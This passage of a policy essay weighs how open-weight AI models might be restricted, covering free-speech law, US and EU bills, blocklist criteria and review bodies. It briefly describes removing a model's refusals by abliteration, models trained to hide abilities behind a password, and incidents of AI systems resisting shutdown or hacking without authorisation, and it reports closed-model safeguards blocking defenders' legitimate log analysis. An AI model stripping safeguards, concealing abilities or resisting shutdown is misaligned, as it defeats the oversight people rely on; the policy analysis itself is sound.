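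Rozenshtein thinks people often exaggerate these cases into the slogan that code is speech. He quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a padlock may be to hand someone the padlock, yet nobody would call the lock speech. In *Corley*, though, the magazine had posted object code as well as source code, and the court didn't think unreadability was enough to settle whether the code was speech. *Corley* therefore helps regulators more on how strictly courts should review a law than on whether weights count as speech at all.

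*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes nearly the opposite view. Paradis separates a language model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. The weights encode a huge collection of human writing that the developers have chosen and arranged. The Supreme Court protects people who compile other people's speech, and it indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* that this protection can cover compiling by algorithm. Paradis asks why the collection should lose that protection when a developer encodes it in a model.

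He thinks it doesn't matter that nobody can read weights, because nobody can read the etched surface of a CD either, and the Court protects music even though a tune has no literal meaning. He adds that weights can carry a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts, and the Chinese government checks training data for this reason.

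The comparison with a CD seems weak to me for general models, because a CD player reproduces the song the band recorded, whereas a model writes sentences its developer never saw or intended. Paradis's point about viewpoint is stronger, because someone who tunes a model on one political movement's writings may well be expressing something by publishing it. A law against models that complete a specified set of cyberattacks would rarely affect such a person, but a law against "uncensored" models could.

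Paradis limits his claim to language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein structures gets only whatever protection scientific data gets. If courts agreed, Congress might find it easier to restrict a specialised model for designing toxins than a chatbot that explains how to make one. He also accepts that a law can sometimes survive strict scrutiny when national security is at stake, and thinks lawmakers could regulate dangerous uses of AI systems more easily than the models themselves.

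Rozenshtein also concedes that a ban could violate the rights of people who use a model to speak, and that someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, he and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield acknowledge that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. The two sides disagree about the starting point, but both allow that a narrow law based on a serious danger could be constitutional.

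### The gun-file rulings

The lawsuits over 3D-printed guns are the closest courts have come to the question of weights, since gun files, like weights, are used by a machine. Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015 over the order to take down its plans. The next year, a federal appeals court voted two to one against suspending the department's rule while the case continued. The majority thought the risk to national security outweighed the company's temporary loss, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge relied on *Corley* to argue that they were. The parties settled in 2018, leaving that question undecided.

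Defense Distributed also challenged New Jersey's law, but the federal appeals court that covers the state ruled against the company in early 2026. The court held that code isn't automatically speech. A judge has to look at what the code does and how people use it to communicate, and Defense Distributed had not described its files in enough detail to show that they qualified as speech.

That approach could make a weights statute difficult to challenge, because a developer would need evidence that people exchange ideas through the weights themselves. Researchers who study how models work might be able to provide it, since they learn things from weights that they couldn't learn from a description. An anonymous uploader who offered a tool for breaking into networks would have a weaker argument. However, courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling, which concerned files that produce an object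 rather than text.

### Prior restraint and Freedman v. Maryland

American courts are much more suspicious of laws that stop people from publishing than of laws that punish them afterwards. They call the first kind a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. A law that made it a crime to distribute hazardous weights would mostly punish people afterwards, with a jury and a high standard of proof. Giving an agency the power to tell hubs which lawful files to remove, or to decide which models a company could publish, would be much closer to a prior restraint.

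The government came close to winning a prior restraint case about weapons in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article, largely because wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The case suggests that judges will take a catastrophic danger seriously, and that an order against one publisher does little good once another has the information.

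*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets out how a system of advance approval has to work when it does affect speech. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. A Maryland court convicted him, although the board admitted that it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because anyone whose film the board rejected had to go to court themselves, with no guarantee of a quick decision.

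The Court required three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Any ban before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo. The court must decide promptly.

For weights, this might mean that an agency could order hubs to suspend a new model but would need a judge to confirm the order within, say, three days. The agency would present its test results, in private if they contained dangerous details, and the developer could dispute them. If the judge wasn't persuaded or didn't rule in time, the hubs could restore the model.

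A short suspension is more valuable for weights than it was for films. Cinemas can still stop showing a film the week after a censor wrongly approves it, but people keep the copies of a model they downloaded on its first day. If the file stayed up until the final ruling, the ruling would often come too late to matter.

Congress might not have to provide all of this. The Supreme Court has said that ordinary permits that don't depend on what someone wants to say, such as permits for large events in a park, do not need the *Freedman* safeguards. If a court saw a capability test as a rule about what a machine does, the agency might only need to offer fair appeals. Vagle would include First Amendment protections in any licensing system without waiting for a court to decide. This seems sensible to me, because the safeguards would require some lawyers and a few days of the agency's work, while without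 them a court could strike down the whole statute.

The Constitution sets other limits besides free speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) also examines administrative law, which affects how much power Congress can give an agency without saying so clearly. Courts now look for explicit permission from Congress when an agency claims authority over a question of great economic or political importance. A statute that told an agency to "address risks from AI" would be a weak basis for removing one of the most popular models on Hugging Face.

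### What Congress is considering

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of some models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a block in federal court. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

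They had not published a text by mid-September, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have. Under the reported terms, the bill would apply to developers of the most advanced models, so it could stop an American company from publishing such a model's weights. None of those terms would require a hub to remove a file that was already public or to deal with an anonymous user's derivative. According to sources quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

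The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, would require certain companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after a serious incident. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to a company only if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

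Very few hubs could meet those conditions. Hugging Face lets visitors run some models on its servers, but the bill would cover it only if it had earned $500 million from one of those models, counting the revenue of affiliates such as Nvidia. A company that only published weights for others to download would probably fall outside the bill too, unless a court decided that a download page was a "similar mechanism". The bill also exempts anyone who provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

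The secretary could change these definitions every year and would have to consider how companies make their weights available, so a later rule might cover some open-weight developers. But the powers would still be poorly suited to them, because a company can cut off its own customers but can't stop a model running on somebody else's computer. An emergency order would even require the company to preserve the weights, which investigators would want to examine.

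Most of the incidents that could trigger an order involve an AI system acting against its operator's wishes, for example by resisting a shutdown. A criminal who deliberately used an open model in an attack might not trigger one. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, justified it in August by citing unauthorised hacks by advanced closed-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Even those hacks might not all qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test, which the bill's definition of an incident excludes.

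If a court decided that the First Amendment covered these systems, the bill's appeals process would be vulnerable. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could then go to an appeals court. *Freedman* requires a censor to start the court case itself, but the bill would never require the government to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

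The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. By late November, the other sponsor, Lori Trahan, was still revising how far the bill would override state laws. Because the bill concerns companies that develop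 and use AI, it wouldn't clearly require hubs to check uploads either.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, were imminent. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. That would seem to rule out another letter like the one that shut down Anthropic's models in June.

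This puts the burden of going to court on the government, as *Freedman* does, and gives officials less power to act in the meantime. Anthropic has an obvious interest in both. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's definition of harm is narrow, so it could be useful for a shared list. But it is doubtful that a judge would ever find that one file on a hub created an imminent risk of that size, since the harm would depend on what an unknown user did with it.

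### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a model's provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider and make any resulting commitments legally binding. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

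This power also covers providers that publish their weights for free. The Act exempts many open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations.

But the power under Article 93 binds a hub only if the hub is also the provider. In an example from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to somebody else's repository is the provider, and the repository isn't. If the Commission asked a French developer to withdraw a model, the developer would have to delete its own page on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face would not have to remove copies that other users had uploaded. Nvidia could receive a request about the Nemotron models because it is their provider, and it would control both the developer's page and its own hub.

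Most derivatives would escape as well. Under the same guidelines, someone who alters a model usually becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

The Commission might reach the copies indirectly. If a withdrawal made it unlawful to keep offering the model in Europe, anyone could report a copy to the hub as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, and a hub that ignored a clear report could lose its protection from liability. A listing body could help by circulating the hashes of withdrawn models. But it isn't settled whether a decision addressed to one provider makes a copy uploaded by someone else illegal, and a hub's lawyers could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

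### Should the law cover open weights at all?

The case for covering open-weight models is that nobody can switch them off after release. It would be odd to require tests and a kill switch only from companies that can still correct a mistake after release. The law should also cover hubs, because the person who strips the safeguards from a model may be anonymous and have no money, which leaves the hub as the only party that a regulator can easily reach.

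In the July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies argued that banning open weights would hurt defenders. Nvidia organised the letter after the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google added their names within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said that it also opposed banning open-weight models, but Masnick accused it of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good".

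Most of the signatories have a commercial reason to support open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people run them on, and many smaller companies build products on models they couldn't afford to train. Hugging Face's experience still supports their argument about defence, because it needed open models to investigate the attack on its own servers. A statute could exempt approved defenders, as New Jersey exempts gun manufacturers, but an organisation under attack may not have time to apply, and many hospitals and small software projects would never think to apply in advance.

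Opponents also argue that banned models would remain available through mirrors, which are copies that other people keep online. Users moved thousands of banned Civitai models to Hugging Face within weeks, and no law can retrieve a file from a private computer. This is a strong objection to banning a model that has been popular for a year. It is weaker when an order comes in the first hours after an upload, while few people have the file, or when it covers a ready-made attack tool whose typical user wouldn't know where else to look.

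Foreign hosts are a more serious obstacle. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. It also says independent tests found their models' safeguards far easier to bypass through prompting than those of American models. A US statute could make Hugging Face remove these models, but their developers could keep offering them from Chinese servers. Congress could order American internet providers to block those sites, but that might repeat Pennsylvania's mistake. A law that fell mainly on American developers could also leave users with fewer open models and a larger share of Chinese ones.

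In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run important technology without depending on foreigners. A French ministry that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that Washington will cut off its access, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Other governments might therefore refuse to copy an American ban, even if they shared its aims, and hubs in their countries could keep hosting the banned weights.

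The Manhattan Institute would use a statute to encourage open releases instead. The leading AI laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including attempts to copy their models. In return for the exemption, the Institute would have them regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. Congress could similarly protect hubs from boycott claims if they shared test results under rules that gave developers a fair hearing. That law wouldn't make any model illegal, so a hub could still host one that the others had refused.

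## Who would decide which weights are listed?

Without a legal definition like the one the Internet Watch Foundation applies, a listing body would have to choose its own criteria. It could list a model based on its capabilities in tests, the danger it adds to what people can already download, or its uploader's stated purpose. A model often meets one of these criteria but not another. Each criterion also takes different skills to apply, so the choice affects who could run the list.

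### Three possible criteria

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures what AI models can do. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's open weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. In a test called ExploitBench, CAISI gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could from each. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the test's goals, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

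A listing body could set a threshold on a scale like this, but the scale doesn't show at what score a model becomes dangerous. The score also depends on how the testers run the model. In some of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without a prompt written by its developer. CAISI also used a compressed copy of the weights, which has a different hash from the full-size copy, so a listing body would have to decide whether one result applies to both files.

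The second criterion, added risk, compares a model with what a malicious user could get anyway. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, so it added to what people could download. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. For a hub, other open-weight models are the better comparison, because a closed model's developer can refuse requests and shut down accounts.

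The risk a model adds also shrinks over time. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it feared misuse. Anyone can now download far more capable models, so blocking GPT-2 today would protect nobody.

A model's declared purpose is the easiest criterion to apply, but an uploader can avoid it by leaving the description blank, as many of the accounts storing CivArchive's files on Hugging Face did.

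### Applying them to three models

GLM-5.2 itself would pass a test of declared purpose, because Z.ai presents it as a general model. It could pass or fail a capability test, depending on the threshold.

Someone could upload a copy of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, perhaps by abliteration, which finds the internal activity associated with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. This doesn't add to the model's knowledge of hacking. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that auditors test the worst case for an open-weight model by first training it for misuse, because an attacker can do the same. The original and the altered copy would get about the same score on such a test, so a listing body that relied on it would have to list both or neither.

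The body that decides the list could list only the altered copy if it judged each file in the state it arrives in, without further training. The list would then keep unskilled users from finding a ready-made tool, which is a reasonable but modest aim. The Institute says people can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes, with a few dozen examples.

How much the alteration matters also depends on the hazard. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step, so the alteration had no refusals to remove on those tasks. The model was more cautious about sensitive biology questions, though it answered them more often than the American models did. An altered copy might therefore be more dangerous in biology, but CAISI didn't test one. Its biology test also measured whether the model answered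 and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

The third model is a narrow one, trained on DNA instead of text. An example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released in 2025. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. If someone trained a copy on those viruses, the copy's page on a hub might contain no suspicious words. A test designed for chatbots wouldn't work either, because the model doesn't answer questions. Virologists would have to judge the sequences it produced, and even they might need a laboratory to find out whether a design worked.

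A listing body would need separate criteria for specialised biological design tools and general language models. CFG compares two American reports that reached quite different conclusions about AI and biology. The National Academies of Sciences found that the design tools couldn't create a pandemic pathogen on their own, while the RAND Corporation warned that language models were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that users still needed considerable scientific expertise at the time.

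The most defensible rule would combine all three criteria. The listing body could use declared purpose to choose which files to test first, and a capability test to decide whether a file is dangerous enough to list. It would then check whether people could easily get the same help from another open-weight model. If they could, listing the file would cause disputes and prevent very little harm.

### Where the threshold could come from

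One starting point is CFG's proposal for tiered release. CFG wants government safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and doesn't propose any numbers itself. Most models would stay open. Above a set threshold, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. In a more restrictive arrangement, researchers could use a model in a controlled environment without receiving its weights.

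Tiered release requires the developer to show that a model is safe before publishing it. A hub that receives thousands of uploads a day can't expect a safety assessment with each one, so the listing body would have to show that a file is dangerous. Tiered release and the blocklist could still use the same thresholds.

According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), China's draft export controls would cover models that need 10^26 computing operations, have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or rank among the world's ten best on relevant leaderboards. Officials could apply these tests easily, but the first two would miss a small model tuned for hacking. The leaderboard test better reflects the risk a model adds to what is already available, since a model drops out of the top ten as better ones arrive,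 but general leaderboards mostly measure harmless skills.

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations for most models and a lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump has since revoked the order.

Another option is to set the threshold by comparing models with human experts. In 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical problems in virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Open-weight models have improved so much since then that a threshold at expert level might cover most of the leading ones. A listing body would probably need a harder test of whether a model helps someone complete the difficult steps of making a weapon.

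Whatever the threshold, developers should have a way to meet it. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners found that removing harmful material from a model's training data could make the model more than ten times as resistant to later misuse as adding safeguards after training. Developers who removed such material would do better on a worst-case test.

### When Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2

After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. A newsletter article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable, but the disclosure doesn't name them.

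Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack, identify the passwords and access keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the attacker's data left its systems.

GLM-5.2 would have been a strong candidate for a blocklist at that moment. It was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, and it did not refuse to work with attack code, which is why it was useful. Hugging Face could still have kept a private copy if the model had been listed, but a smaller company hit by a similar attack that week might have found nothing suitable to download. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model before they need one.

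This account comes from one company, which doesn't say whether a weaker open-weight model could have done the job. Hugging Face also used Z.ai's original release, so the case is a good argument against listing capable general models but provides little evidence about copies that someone has tuned for attacks.

If closed-model companies approved defenders in advance and these exceptions worked reliably, defenders would lose less when a hub removed an open-weight model. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests that a provider could verify that logs came from the customer's own systems and then relax its safeguards for that task, though OpenMined is promoting its own technology for this kind of check. Hugging Face said that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on closed models.

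### How many flags would be wrong?

A listing body might want to test every model on a hub instead of waiting for reports. An illustrative calculation suggests why this would work poorly. Siddiq and colleagues reported that Hugging Face hosted 2.1 million models. Suppose 0.1% of them are hazardous, and an automated test catches 95% of the hazardous models (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

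| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,995 | 20,979 | 22,974 |
| Cleared | 105 | 2,076,921 | 2,077,026 |
| Total | 2,100 | 2,097,900 | 2,100,000 |

Only about 9% of the flags would be right. The test wrongly flags only a small share of harmless models, but there are so many of them that false flags would outnumber correct ones by ten to one. If an expert needed a day to review each flagged model, reviewing them all would take about a century of one person's working time. If only one model in 10,000 were hazardous, fewer than 1% of the flags would be right.

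A second test would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. If it were equally accurate, about 1,895 hazardous models and 210 harmless ones would still be flagged, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. Real tests would probably make some of the same errors, such as mistaking a model that teaches network defence for one that attacks networks.

The listing body could also start with models that people have reported, or that descend from very capable ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 such models were hazardous, the original test would correctly flag 950 of the hazardous ones and wrongly flag 90 harmless ones. This approach would use experts' time much better, though it would miss hazardous models that nobody reported.

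A sensitivity of 95% may be optimistic, because uploaders can hide what a model is able to do. Researchers have trained models to conceal an ability unless the user's request contains a password. Further training often brings the ability back, but retraining every file would make testing much slower. The number of files is also growing. Nvidia put it at more than 3 million in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. At that size, the same test would wrongly flag about 30,000 models.

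### Five possible listing bodies

Several kinds of organisation could make the final decision. None of them has every quality the job needs.

| Listing body | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legal authority | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub staff | Know the site, but few know weapons | Weak if the hub's owner publishes models | Hours | Contract with the uploader | The hub's own appeals, plus duties under EU law |
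| Industry consortium | Can pool members' specialists | Members may compete with listed developers | Days, if members agree | None of its own | Mainly to members |
| Independent charity | Must hire or borrow specialists | Good if no funder dominates | Days or weeks | None of its own | To trustees and funders |
| Government evaluator | Strong, with access to secret intelligence | Vulnerable to political pressure | Weeks | None to list models at present | To ministers or the president, and the legislature |
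| Court or tribunal | Relies on expert witnesses | Strongest | Days for urgent orders, otherwise months or years | Can issue binding orders | Public reasons and higher courts |

#### Hub staff and the singing presidents

Hub staff can act fastest, but they can be inconsistent, as when Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the co-founder who removed one of the models cited both the software licence's ban on political uses and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent.

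Both reasons applied equally to models of Joe Biden singing, but 404 Media found that Hugging Face was still hosting some of those. The company had confirmed a few weeks earlier that China had blocked its site. Hugging Face may have been trying to please the Chinese government, or staff may simply have received a complaint about Xi and none about Biden.

Even the innocent explanation would be a problem for a shared list, because every hub would copy one company's uneven decisions. When a listing body adds a file, it should look for other files to which the same reason applies, and either list them or record why it didn't.

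Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes it harder for the site's staff to appear neutral. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says it has published more than 500 models on the site, which makes it one of the largest contributors. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

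#### A consortium or a charity

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, already has an agreement for sharing information about threats and dangerous capabilities. Its members employ people who test models for biological and cyber hazards. But most members earn far more from closed models than from open ones, so they would gain customers if hubs removed a strong free alternative. A consortium would be more credible if open-weight developers and small hubs had as much say as the large companies, and if members couldn't vote on their competitors' models.

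A charity would find it easier to stay neutral, but it would need money. The UK AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. A charity that tested only a few reported models would need much less, but it would still need to pay for powerful computers, good security and scarce specialists. If hubs provided most of the money, the charity should have several funders and multi-year contracts, so that no hub could punish it for an unwelcome decision.

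#### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Government evaluators have the best claim to expertise because they have tested several open-weight models and can consult intelligence agencies. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and NIST, its parent agency, lists a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These results could greatly help a listing body. But CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, by which time many people would have downloaded it.

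CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its published mandate, CAISSI is to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks, help industry write voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers. The mandate doesn't mention listing models or ordering hubs to remove them. A list from an agency under the commerce secretary could also raise the problem of official pressure that the Supreme Court identified in *Bantam Books*.

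Under its mandate, CAISI must also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai could therefore reasonably doubt that it would treat them the same as their American competitors.

The US AI testing agency may also be moving closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. Mint reports that the agency's budget is only $10 million a year.

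The British institute has more money but no more power. It tests closed models under voluntary agreements, which can be fragile. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. That fragility matters less for a weights blocklist, since the institute can download open-weight models like anyone else.

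According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the further AI protections Britain announced in October 2026 contained no new regulatory powers and no obligations on developers. The UK AI Security Institute could therefore advise a listing body, but it would need new authority from Parliament to run a list that hubs had to follow.

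#### A court or tribunal

Judges would be too slow to decide which weights to list, but they could hear appeals. Britain's Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission already hears appeals from groups that the home secretary has put on the list of banned terrorist organisations. It can examine secret evidence, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the group's interests. A similar tribunal for models could study the dangerous answers a model gave in tests without publishing them.

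In 2007, the commission ordered the government to take the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, off the list. By the time the government complied, the group had been listed for seven years. A developer whose model stayed blocked for that long would gain nothing from winning an appeal, so a tribunal for models would need strict deadlines.

The safest arrangement would divide the work among three bodies. A government evaluator or independent laboratory would test the model, a charity would decide whether the results met the published criteria, and a tribunal or panel of outside experts would hear appeals. The tester would then have no reason to defend the listing, and no organisation would review its own decisions. Each hub would still decide how to respond to a listing under its own terms.

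### A fair procedure

In October 2001, the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's highest court ruled in his favour in 2008, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The UN appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases and removed Kadi from its list in 2012. Losing a place on a model hub is far less serious, but a developer would also need to know the evidence to answer it.

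A listing body should therefore contact the developer before listing a model, through the hub if the uploader is anonymous. It should give the developer the hash of the weights, the test used, the model's score and the threshold for listing, and allow a few days for a reply. It could leave out the model's dangerous answers. If waiting would be too risky, hubs could suspend downloads immediately while an outside reviewer makes a quick decision, in the spirit of *Freedman*.

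The European Union's Digital Services Act normally requires a hub that removes a file to give the uploader a statement of reasons. In it, the hub must describe the facts behind the decision, say whether it used automated tools, and explain how to challenge the removal. If the hub relies on its terms of service, it must identify the rule and explain why the file breaks it.

A message that said only "this file matched a shared list" would not meet these requirements. The listing body would have to give each hub enough evidence to explain the decision. The Act expressly mentions removing content and restricting its visibility, but not refusing a file at upload. A refusal has the same effect, so a careful hub would explain refusals too.

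Larger platforms must offer free appeals for at least six months after a decision. They can't leave the answer entirely to software, so a person would have to look at the evidence, and a hub could not reject a complaint just by running the hash check again. An uploader who is still unhappy can go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind the platform. These bodies could judge whether a hub had applied its rules properly, but few could repeat a test of cyberattacks or virus design.

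The Act puts these duties on the hub, not on an outside organisation that supplies hashes. Hubs' contracts with the listing body should therefore require it to answer their questions and reconsider disputed entries. A successful appeal at one hub should correct the entry at every hub, as Douek proposed for terrorist content.

Entries should also expire, perhaps after a year, unless the listing body tests the model again and finds that it still adds risk. Some might need an earlier review. GLM-5.2 may have led other open-weight models for only a few weeks, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by the 27th, according to the National Law Review.

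An outside auditor should retest a random sample of listed files every year. The auditor could also slip harmless models into the listing body's queue to see how many it wrongly lists. Another check could be whether the body treats models with similar scores alike, regardless of company or country. The published results should include the number of appeals and how many succeeded. Without the sample and the planted models, a low number of appeals could mean that the list was accurate or that developers had given up on appealing.

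### Should the list be public?

Publishing the list would let developers, journalists and researchers check it for mistakes, but it could also be a catalogue for people who want dangerous models. A hash can't be used to recreate a model, but it can help someone find one, as the archivists' website did for banned Civitai models.

This danger varies from model to model. Criminals would learn nothing new from seeing GLM-5.2 on the list, because its abilities are already public. But if an obscure derivative with a harmless name were listed, they would learn that experts had tested it and found it effective, which they couldn't learn from its page.

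Secrecy would do little to stop evasion, since nobody needs to see the list to alter a file. Secret lists can also leak. In March 2009, WikiLeaks published what it said was the Australian communications regulator's secret list of banned websites. The regulator said the list was not its own, although some addresses were the same. The leak gave the public a directory of illegal material, but also revealed that the list included a Queensland dentist's website, which few people would otherwise have known to ask about. The minister responsible said criminals had hacked the site.

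Secrecy can also hide government involvement, as with is-informed letters. The only public record of the April 2025 letter restricting Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China was Nvidia's filing for investors, according to the National Law Review.

A listing body could publish its criteria, the number of entries for each hazard, and its tests where that was safe, but share the hashes only with hubs and auditors. Developers who proved they controlled the uploading account could check whether their files were listed. The listing body could also name well-known models, since keeping those secret protects nobody, and publish its reasons for listing obscure ones once hubs had removed the copies they could find.
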